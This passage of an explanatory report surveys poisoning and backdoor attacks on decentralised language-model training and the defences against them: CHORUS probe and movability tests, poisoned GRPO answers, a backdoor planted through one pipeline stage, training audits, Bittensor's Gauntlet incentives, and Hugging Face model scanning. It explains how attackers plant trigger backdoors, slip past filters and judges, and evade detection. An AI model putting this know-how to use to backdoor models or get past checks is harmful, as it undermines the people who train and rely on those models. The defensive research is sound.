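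The honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, but a neighbour that averaged the hostile adapter into its own absorbed part of the backdoor and passed some of it on in the next round. The backdoor had little visible effect for about twelve rounds, so an audit halfway through would probably have found nothing wrong. The attack success rate then climbed steeply. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant averaged 78% by the last round, compared with a refusal rate of about 5% when there was no attacker. Across two models and two datasets, the attacker's direct neighbours averaged 48% to 63%.

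Median and Krum are a poor fit here. Each participant sees only three adapters from others, and these would differ even without poisoning because they are trained on different data. The participants also have no shared test set and no model they know to be clean.

### Testing adapters by their behaviour

Biswas and colleagues designed CHORUS, in which recipients load each adapter and watch how it behaves. Each participant sets aside a few of its own examples to build test prompts and never shares them. A recipient rejects an adapter that fails either the probe test or the movability test.

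The probe test relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in a prompt. The recipient picks an unusual word, such as "Placid", and writes a prompt with three sample questions and answers. Two are normal, but the third question contains the unusual word and its answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new, harmless question containing the same word. A clean adapter usually answers it, whereas an adapter that has learned to refuse after one odd word readily copies the refusal. The recipient tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. All recipients of the same adapter share their scores and reject it if a majority flagged it.

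The recipient doesn't need to guess the attacker's trigger to test an adapter. In one test, even with the word "the" in place of the trigger, a poisoned adapter refused 60% of the prompts, while a clean one refused 6.7%.

The movability test looks for a sentence that the adapter has memorised. Recipients first collect phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's answers, using prompts in which nothing suggests a refusal. They pool these phrases, and each recipient then measures how much more likely an adapter is to produce a phrase after seeing it in the prompt. For an adapter *θ* and a phrase *y*, this is

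Δ(*θ*, *y*) = average of [log *p*(*y* | prompt that shows *y*) − log *p*(*y* | prompt without *y*)],

divided by the length of the phrase. A clean adapter finds the attacker's refusal unlikely at first, so seeing it makes a big difference. A poisoned adapter already finds it likely, so seeing it changes little. The recipient compares the two:

ratio = Δ(received adapter, *y*) / Δ(own adapter, *y*).

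The recipient rejects the received adapter if, for any phrase, that adapter's movement divided by the movement of the recipient's own adapter is below 0.1. In one case, the recipient's own adapter moved by 1.07 and the hostile one by −0.08, a ratio of −0.07. Common phrases such as "Here is the" would make the test unreliable because every adapter has learned them, so the recipient drops phrases that barely move its own adapter.

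A hostile recipient can lie about its probe score or add useless phrases to the pool, but it can't decide the result of anyone else's movability test, because every recipient runs that test itself. Participants keep a record of past rejections. They stop using a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row and eject a neighbour who keeps failing, but they check again ten rounds later in case they were wrong.

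### What CHORUS stopped

The table shows the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours, and the wrongful rejection rate. AlignIns is an older method that rejects adapters whose parameters point in a different direction from those of the others.

| Model and dataset | Success, no defence | Success, AlignIns | Success, CHORUS | Wrongful rejection, AlignIns | Wrongful rejection, CHORUS |
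|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS missed none of the hostile adapters in these runs. The remaining refusal rate of 2.2% or less is about what the models show without any backdoor, since a defence given the attacker's identity did only slightly better. AlignIns missed 3% to 25% of the hostile adapters. Its developers designed it for a server that sees every update, but even when the researchers let it compare all 16 adapters, it rejected nearly half of the honest ones in the first round.

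CHORUS needed both tests. In a comparison on Llama 2 and Alpaca, the probe test alone caught 90.3% of the hostile adapters and the movability test alone caught 91.8%. The probe test works from the first round but becomes less effective as the backdoor becomes established, because a demonstration then has less effect on the adapter. The movability test doesn't work in the first few rounds, because the recipients haven't yet collected enough phrases.

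The researchers also tried an attacker who knew the recipients' probe words and trained the adapter to answer normally when those words appeared. By round 15 this adapter passed the probe test, with refusal rates of 0% to 17%, but it failed the movability test. CHORUS also caught the attackers when there were two or three at once, and it caught an attacker who tried to blend in by averaging its neighbours' adapters. Each of these results comes from a single run.

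The main weakness is that every test involved a refusal. The probe test would not detect a backdoor that made a model write insecure code. The movability test needs a fixed phrase that recurs, so an attacker who taught the model many different refusals might get past it, and the paper doesn't report trying this. The movability cut-off of 0.1 also leaves little margin. Most honest adapters had ratios near 1, but the lowest was 0.110.

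CHORUS still assumes that most participants in every neighbourhood are honest. When each participant has three neighbours, two hostile recipients could outvote the honest one in the probe test and have a good adapter rejected. Screening also made each run take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

At the highest wrongful rejection rate, 4.7%, each run had about 47 wrongful rejections and 72 correct ones. If attackers were rarer, most rejected adapters would come from honest participants, as in the earlier example of 100,000 contributions.

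### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Participants can also share what their models write. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Answers are short texts, so participants can produce them on separate machines and exchange them with little bandwidth. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, November 2025) examines what happens when some participants send poisoned answers.

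In the training method they studied, GRPO, a correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then uses each answer's advantage over the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a group has four answers and only the attacker's is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the attacker's answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. If the attacker has added a strange sentence to a correct solution, that sentence gets the same boost as the arithmetic. The attack weakens as honest models improve, because a correct answer then earns a smaller advantage.

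Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the vertical setting, each participant chooses its own problems and writes the whole group of answers. In the horizontal setting, all participants work on the same problems and each supplies part of every group. They trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds. One of the four participants was hostile and supplied 25% of the answers.

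| Attack | Setting | Result in honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed phrase | Horizontal | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds |
| Teaching that 2 + 2 = 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Using the attacker's code library | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Making answers needlessly long | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

When a smaller share of participants was hostile, the horizontal attack eventually failed. The vertical attack stayed almost as effective, because the attacker writes every answer in a group and so controls what the poisoned ones compete against. The researchers calculate that poison works best when it makes up about half of a group and is still fairly effective at a fifth. Hiding the correct solutions from participants didn't help, since an attacker can solve each problem several times and use the most common result.

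One of the two defences tested can be used when all participants have the same model. The recipient checks whether each word of an answer is among the 50 the model was most likely to write next. This stopped the added phrase and the code library. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is a fairly likely guess after "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, which the model had written itself.

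The other defence used a separate language model as a judge, which set an answer's reward to zero if it found anything wrong or irrelevant. It also stopped the phrase and the code library. The false arithmetic spread for 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers got through again. A length limit would help with the long answers, but would also cut off solutions that need to be long.

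The judge's error rates depended heavily on its instructions and, less predictably, on its size. The table shows the share of answers that each version accepted.

| Judge | Added phrase | False arithmetic | Honest solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 billion parameters, explains first | 3.8% | 1.5% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 86% | 19.4% | 95% |
| 7 billion, explains first | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
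| 32 billion, explains first | 37% | 1.2% | 96% |

The researchers used the 14-billion-parameter judge that explains before giving a verdict, which had a low miss rate but rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge rejected far fewer good solutions but often ignored the added phrase, perhaps because it concentrated on the mathematics. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, for instance by addressing instructions to it, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest.

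### A participant who holds one part of the model

When a model is too large for one participant's machine, a group may split its layers into stages. Each participant holds one stage, processes the numbers from the stage before, and passes on the results. Participants in the middle never see the training text or the finished answers, so they seem to have little opportunity to attack the model.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, April 2026) shows that controlling one stage of a model can be enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers split a model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. Before the shared training began, the attacker privately trained a copy of the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present, changing only the second stage. During the shared training on financial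 conversations, the attacker gradually added the difference between the original and altered versions of that stage to the shared model.

With the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. The model learned its financial task almost as well as before, so the other participants would have noticed nothing in the usual measurements. When the group later trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them. Adding the whole difference at the start was less effective, because the later safety training erased it.

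The paper doesn't test any defences. Median and Krum can't help if only one participant holds the stage, because there are no other updates to compare with that participant's. Assigning several participants to the same stage would allow comparison, but would also multiply the computation needed for training.

### Checking that the training happened as declared

An auditor could instead check the work itself. In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, October 2025), a trainer reports the parameters before and after a training step, the batch of examples and the settings. The auditor repeats the step and accepts the result only if

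‖*W*_auditor − *W*_trainer‖ < *ε*,

where *W* stands for the resulting parameters and *ε* allows for small differences between runs.

Repeating every training step in full would double the computation. Seddik and colleagues save time by having the auditor update only the model's last layers. Given the same starting parameters and batch, a single step changes those layers in the same way whether or not the earlier layers are also updated. Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, so detection gets worse.

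In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch. Checking the final layer revealed the poisoning when 10% of the examples were poisoned for most of the models, and 50% for Llama 3.2, though including a few more layers made the check more sensitive. A trainer who secretly ran extra poisoned steps was easier to catch, because the parameters had moved further.

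Such an audit shows only that the trainer used the declared data. A trainer who declares a poisoned batch will pass, so someone still has to inspect the examples, but participants in federated learning joined on the condition that nobody would see their data. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method suits adapters poorly because adapter training normally leaves the final layer unchanged.

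The shortcut would also miss an attacker who controls a middle stage. That attacker alters the second stage directly, and the last layers change in that step exactly as they should. Repeating the step for all layers would reveal the alteration, but would take as much computation as training.

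## Gauntlet: paying anonymous contributors to train a language model

Gauntlet, a system for training a language model on strangers' computers, tests what each update does to the model. Checking an update by repeating the participant's training steps would require the same hardware and settings, and an open project can't insist on either. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gauntlet works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO. Anyone can register without giving a name or asking for approval, whereas earlier projects that trained language models over the internet accepted only approved participants.

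### From an update to a score

Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. Participants train their own copies of the model and upload compressed updates to online storage, where everyone can read them.
2. A validator, which is a participant that scores the others, runs quick checks on many participants and tests the updates of a few chosen at random.
3. The validator revises its scores, which decide how much each participant earns.
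4. Everyone downloads the updates of the highest-scoring participants, combines them and applies the result, so that all copies of the model stay the same.

The main test measures loss, a number that is high when the model predicts text badly. The validator calculates

LossScore = *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ, *D*),

where *θ* stands for the model's current parameters, Δ for the participant's update, *D* for a random sample of the training data and *β* for the size of a trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the step and 2.494 after it, the LossScore is 0.006. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. Microsoft's bounty scheme also paid for a fall in error, but there the provider fixed the test data in advance.

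The trial step is smaller than the training step because a single update is noisier than a combination of many, and large steps made the rankings inconsistent. Even with a small step, a participant's score could change a lot from one round to the next. The order of the participants was steadier, and those who had trained on more data usually ranked higher.

The validator therefore uses the LossScores only to rank the participants it has just tested. It feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill treats each test as a match and keeps a running estimate of each participant's strength. These estimates also let the validator compare participants it has never tested in the same round.

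### Exposing copied updates

Because all updates are public, a participant could skip training and upload someone else's update before the round closes. One person could also open several accounts and upload the same update from each. A copy lowers the loss as much as the original, so the LossScore alone would reward it.

To prevent this, the validator assigns each participant some text to train on in that round. It then measures the LossScore twice, on the assigned text and on random text. An honest participant's update should help more with the assigned text. A copied update came from training on other text, so it should help about equally with both. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

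new *μ* = *γ* × old *μ* + (1 − *γ*) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text).

The sign is +1 if the update did better on the assigned text and −1 if it did worse, and *γ* sets how slowly the average changes. With *γ* = 0.9, a newcomer who starts at zero and gets +1 ten times in a row reaches 0.65. A copier gets +1 and −1 about equally often, so their average stays near zero. The participant's overall score is *μ* multiplied by the running rating, so a copier's score is also near zero, however good the copied updates are.

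The test shows that a participant trained on the assigned text, but not what else they trained on. Lidin and colleagues deliberately leave this unchecked because they want participants to compete by using more data or better settings. Someone who trains on both the assigned text and poisoned documents would still pass. A copier might also pass by training briefly on the assigned text and adding the result to another participant's update. The paper gives no figures for how many copiers the test caught or how many honest participants it penalised.

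### Quick checks and oversized updates

Testing an update on text takes computing power, so the validator tests only a few participants this way. It can check many more for simple faults, such as a missing or late upload or data in the wrong format. It also checks whether a participant's copy of the model has drifted from its own. Each participant sends two values from every block of parameters, and the check fails if they differ from the validator's values by more than about three training steps on average.

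Each failure multiplies *μ* by 0.75, so four in a row reduce it to 32% of its former value and eight reduce it to 10%. The validator always includes the current top participants in these checks, so one whose connection breaks will soon lose their place to another.

A participant could still try to outweigh the others by sending one enormous update, so the system divides each update by its length before combining the updates. This gives an update a thousand times too large no more influence than a normal one. The system then moves every parameter by the same small amount, up or down depending on the direction of the combined change.

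Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often get poor loss scores as well. That seems doubtful, because the validator also uses only the directions when it tests an update, and multiplying an update by a thousand doesn't change them. Dividing each update by its length is probably the main protection against bad scaling. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty and hostile participants, but they give no measurements. It does not protect against a harmful update of normal size, a weakness it shares with the median and Krum.

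### What squared scores do to multiple accounts

A participant's share of the reward is

(score − lowest score)² / (sum of the same quantity for all participants).

Suppose the lowest score is 0. A participant who puts ten graphics processors behind one account and scores 10 gets a weight of 10² = 100. If the same person instead runs ten accounts with one processor each, and each account scores 1, the accounts' combined weight is 10 × 1² = 10, which is 90% less.

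Squaring scores defends against Sybil attacks only if weaker accounts score much lower. An account that scored 10 would have a weight of 100, but ten accounts that scored 4 each would have a combined weight of 160. The ten accounts would break even at about 3.2 each (10/√10). Because the ratings come from rankings, an account with a tenth of the hardware won't necessarily get a tenth of the score, and Lidin and colleagues don't report what it would get.

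The subtraction in the formula also creates a weakness. Scores can be negative, and one very low score raises every other account's weight before squaring, which helps weak accounts most.

| Lowest score in the network | Weight of one account scoring 10 | Total weight of ten accounts scoring 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| −2 | 144 | 90 |
| −5 | 225 | 360 |

Someone with ten weak accounts could perhaps use an eleventh to push the lowest score down on purpose.

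The squared rule affects only pay. All participants on the list of top scorers have equal influence on the model, and the rest have none. The list had 15 places in the first public run, so an attacker holding three would supply a fifth of every combined update. Such an attacker may not care how the reward is divided. The computation needed to produce several good updates per round is a more serious obstacle, and it grows with the size of the model.

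### Two models trained by strangers

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The validators could test five participants per round, and the system combined the updates of the top 15. The finished model and a model that the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short text. On two other tests, their scores differed by no more than half a percentage point.

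This comparison matches the two models by number of training steps, though they may have processed different amounts of text. The conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens, while the researchers could only estimate that the paid participants had processed between 100 and 200 billion. The paid participants' model learned faster in the first half of the run, perhaps because they processed extra text to earn more. The incentive was meant to encourage this, but the method may therefore have needed more computing for the same result.

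*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and 16.9 had their updates included, out of a maximum of 20. So the system usually left out several updates even though there was room for more. The paper attributes this to failed checks and poor quality but doesn't say how many of the rejected updates came from cheats.

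For this run, the team changed the system to combine updates by scaling them relative to their median length and averaging them, without reducing the result to directions.

The table compares the model, before any chat training, with two models of similar size that single organisations trained in data centres. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
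|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
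| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, after training on less text than either. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final stage of training on more carefully chosen data, which raised its score from 62.5. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was far behind the best models of its own time. But it was much better than earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained by approved participants, scored 32.7 on MMLU.

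The runs are good evidence against the worry that anonymous contributors will ruin a model if they can make money by cheating. Contributors to these runs had that incentive, and whatever cheating took place did not ruin the models.

### The missing test for poisoning

Neither paper reports an experiment with a deliberate poisoner. The 2025 paper's simulations of the rating system had three participants: an ordinary one, one who trained on twice as much text, and one who paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The second participant's rating rose and the third's fell, which shows that the system can detect extra work and technical trouble.

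Lidin and colleagues admit two gaps: "peers whose malicious behavior is not detected by the incentive mechanism" and "a single bad value sent before the peer can be downweighted".

The second gap exists because Gauntlet rates people instead of approving each update. If 25 participants are active and the validator tests five at random, each update has an 80% chance of not getting the loss test. Even when the validator tests a bad update, the result only lowers the participant's running rating, which is built up over many rounds. A participant with a long good record could therefore get at least one harmful update into the model. The size limits keep the damage from one such update small, so a patient attacker would want to send many that look normal.

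A backdoor would suit that attacker, because a backdoored update can still lower the loss on ordinary text. By a rough estimate, planting one might take up only a small part of the attacker's training. In the Covenant-72B run, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of a round's tokens. The attacker could train honestly on the other 96.4%, and the update would probably still rank well.

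The backdoor might not survive. Averaging with about 16 clean updates would weaken it, although the attacker could repeat the poison in many of the roughly 6,200 rounds. Compression might also interfere, since participants send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and carry the rest over to later rounds. Afterwards, the team did its own fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens to make a chat version. In other experiments, such clean training weakened some backdoors and left others working.

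The benchmark scores can't show whether a contributor poisoned Covenant-72B, since ordinary tests miss backdoors. The team has published intermediate and final versions of the model, so outsiders could look for hidden behaviour. If they found any, they might have trouble tracing it to a contributor. The storage system records when each update arrived, but each participant owns the storage that holds their updates and could presumably delete them.

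### How validators agree on pay

A dishonest validator could give its friends high scores. Bittensor therefore combines the scores of several validators, each of which has put tokens at risk as a stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains the method. For each participant, the program finds the highest score that validators holding at least half the total stake gave or exceeded, then lowers any higher score to that level. In this example, three validators score the same participant.

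| Validator | Stake | Score given | Score after the cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 45% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Only 20% of the stake supports a score of 0.9, but 55% supports at least 0.3. The participant's pay depends on the stake-weighted average of the final scores, which the cut lowers from 0.375 to 0.255. The third validator also earns less, because validators' rewards depend on how much of their scoring remains after the cut.

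This protects honest participants if most of the stake is honest. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with 60% of the stake could hold their share against colluding cheats if honest participants did 60% of the useful work. When validators' scores varied more, honest participants had to do 73%. Gauntlet's loss measurements vary a lot, so training a model may be one of the harder cases.

The method is less helpful when only one validator notices a problem. If the third validator found a backdoor and changed its score to 0, the average would fall to 0.16, and the attacker would keep more than half of the original pay. The stake-weighted median treats a single validator who finds a real problem much like one who is cheating.

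Even when validators agree on pay, a single validator can decide what enters the model. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake, which may hold much less than half of the total, chose the 15 participants whose updates everyone combined. It also told newcomers where to download the current model. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and write that later versions could decentralise it.

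### Validators who copy the scores

Testing updates costs money, which a validator can save by copying other validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how copiers read the public scores, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit it as their own. Because the system rewards agreement and copiers hardly ever differ from the median, copying can earn more per token of stake than honest testing, which sometimes produces a different score. If many validators copy, the apparent agreement of a large group may rest on tests by one or two, and a bad participant can stay in longer.

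The remedy is to hide new scores for a time. Validators encrypt their scores before submitting them, and the blockchain reveals them after a set period, so a copier can use only old scores. This hurts the copier only if participants' rankings have changed in the meantime. Bittensor acknowledges that nothing can prevent copying if the rankings hardly change. That could be a problem for Gauntlet, since its running ratings are meant to be steady.

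*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, tested the remedy on past data from 30 of Bittensor's subnets. A subnet is a separate market within the network, with its own task and scoring. The researchers added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake and hid the scores for up to about a day. The delay pushed the copier's return per token below the median validator's in 20 subnets, but in the other ten, copying still paid at least as well.

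Copying remained worthwhile on all 30 subnets even when the scores were hidden. A validator can attract other people's tokens and keep 18% of their earnings, so the researchers expected copiers to continue as long as they earned more than 82% of the median return. Copiers' returns stayed above that level on every subnet. On most subnets, hiding the scores for about six hours had nearly the full effect, and longer delays mainly slowed the recognition of good newcomers.

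### Who holds the stake

A small share of wallets also holds most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed nearly two years of records from all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could control a majority of the stake by cooperating.

These figures somewhat overstate how concentrated control was, because they include the people who do the subnet's work as well as validators, and many of those workers need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about two thirds of the stake in the median subnet, which is still a lot for a system whose guarantee depends on an honest majority of stake. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers, and one investor may own several wallets.

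Lui and Sun also found that, for the people doing the work, rewards correlated only weakly with the trust scores they received from validators (about 0.1 to 0.3 in most subnets) and more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8). A payment rule meant to reward quality should link rewards more closely to the scores, though the correlations don't prove that stake caused the higher pay.

They propose capping how much of a wallet's stake counts. The cap raised the number of wallets needed for a majority in their tests, though a large holder could get round it by splitting tokens among several wallets. Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data ends in February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so it may not describe the network that produced Covenant-72B.

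### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B paper, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. The company had developed Gauntlet and ran three subnets, including the one that trained the model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over the three people who manage network upgrades. Both men were among the co-authors of the 2025 Gauntlet paper. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, stopped the team from moderating its own channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure the company.

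Steeves replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he denied that he could suspend payments. He confirmed selling some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, which he said were not running, but put the amount at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also confirmed temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, saying Dare was removing honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrades. The German trade site BTC-ECHO noted at the time, in *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, that nobody had independently confirmed Covenant's allegations.

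The sale of tokens matters for the reward scheme even if Steeves meant no harm. In *State of Bittensor*, a May 2026 report for the trading firm FalconX, Gaspar explains that since November 2025 a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much TAO investors move into or out of it. A large sale can therefore reduce a subnet's share, however good its participants' updates are. Gaspar also reports that in mid-April, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens set aside for the people doing the work. Those people may have been earning nothing from the network, in which case a careful scoring formula would have had little effect on their behaviour.

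Covenant's departure also hurt people who held its subnet tokens. Gaspar writes that the company sold all its tokens and that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. In Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026), Astrid Intelligence, a London company that follows the network, says only that the departing operator sold "a significant portion" of its holdings. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Gaspar thinks Steeves refuted many of the allegations, but this is mostly Steeves's word against Dare's, and Gaspar discloses that he benefits from interest in Bittensor.

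Steeves then proposed requiring subnet owners to lock up their tokens to keep control, which would make a sudden sale harder. Bittensor also plans to replace the three people in charge of upgrades with a rotating group of leading subnet operators and validators by the end of 2026. *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, reports that Steeves rebuilt Covenant's old training subnet within four days, giving it a new name and replacing Covenant's mechanism with a new one. He announced that it would train a model with a trillion parameters. In May, Gaspar described work there on a model with one billion parameters.

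## Hugging Face: scanning uploaded models

Outsiders also contribute finished models, and the company Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 repositories there, each a folder containing a model and its supporting files. Most are harmless, but anyone who downloads one loads a stranger's files onto their own computer.

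### What happens after an upload

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can publish a model without waiting for approval. According to the company's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file after each upload or change and gives it an "ok" or "infected" badge. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. If any file looks unsafe, the repository's page shows a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The company also takes some models down after people report them.

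Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. PickleScan looks for dangerous operations in one common type of model file. ClamAV is a general antivirus program that Cisco has extended to detect malicious code in model files. Another tool looks for passwords that uploaders left in by mistake. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also supply their own scanners.

### Harmful code and harmful weights

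Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can call almost any Python function. An attacker can add an instruction that steals passwords or opens the computer to remote control, and it runs as soon as someone loads the model.

A file without any harmful instructions can still hold a harmful model. If someone fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, then saves it in the usual way, the new file differs from the original only in its weights. A scanner that checks the files' instructions will therefore give both the same result.

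A backdoored model can also be almost identical to the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoored copy of Microsoft's open model Phi-2 in which about 0.0002% of the parameters were changed, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.8 billion. Someone with a trusted copy of the original could find the changes by comparing the two. Checking the file against the publisher's hash doesn't help if the publisher poisoned it.

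### What the scan totals count

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to the company's *4M Models Scanned*. Later that year, Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, announced continuous checks of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories against VirusTotal's malware database. VirusTotal (2025) was also adding tools designed for model files.

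Protect AI found issues in about 3.7% of the repositories, assuming each flagged model had its own repository. Far fewer are probably malicious. Protect AI treats any code that runs when a model loads as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code. JFrog's scanner is supposed to be more selective. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model files is not always malicious, and says that JFrog analyses what the code does.

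### A test with published exploits

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Hugging Face's scanners recognised attacks that were already public. The researchers had found six flaws in Keras, a popular tool for building models, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced as a safer alternative to pickle. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded an undisguised exploit for each, with Hugging Face's permission, along with five Keras models for comparison.

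| Uploaded files | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploits for the six flaws | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Malicious model with a custom function | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless models with a custom function | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless models without one | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two exploits that passed as "Safe" used Skops's own file format, which none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model", and Hugging Face displayed these results as "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate.

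The final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This helped with one exploit that only Protect AI caught, but it also means a single false alarm can get a good model labeled unsafe. Both harmless models with a custom function were labeled "Unsafe" because of JFrog, the scanner that is supposed to analyze what code does. Protect AI rated them only suspicious.

The test was small, and the developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws. But a wrong "Safe" label matters because people rely on it. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable using a site with built-in scanners.

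### Code outside the model file

New model designs often need extra Python code, which the uploader puts in the repository with the model file. This code runs when the model is loaded if the user has turned on a setting to trust the repository's code. Siddiq and colleagues measured how common this is on five model-sharing sites and compared how the sites check uploads, as of October 2025.

| Site | Repositories | With custom code | Documented check on uploads |
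|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.74% | Automatic scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.20% | No automatic scans |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.65% | No automatic scans |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | No automatic scans |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review every contribution |

Hugging Face has the lowest percentage but by far the largest number, 36,697 repositories. The researchers ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other model scanners on the repositories they collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs when a model is loaded. These tools mainly inspect model files, so the result does not mean the code was safe.

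General code-checking tools reported a lot more. One tool found at least one weakness in 7.7% of Hugging Face's repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned a minor programming habit. A search for known malware signatures mostly matched an ordinary file format for 3D drawings. The survey found a lot of careless code but did not confirm any attacks.

OpenMMLab's maintainers can read everything because they have only 16 repositories. On Hugging Face, people created 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025 alone. None of the five sites fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

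### Watching models run

Scanners can also run a model and observe what it does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present ModelShield, which loads each model on an isolated machine and, if necessary, feeds it made-up input. It records every request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It then sets aside the requests made by the software that loads the model and compares the rest with 195 attack patterns. For example, it raises an alarm if a model opens a password file during loading and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if the model only opens the file.

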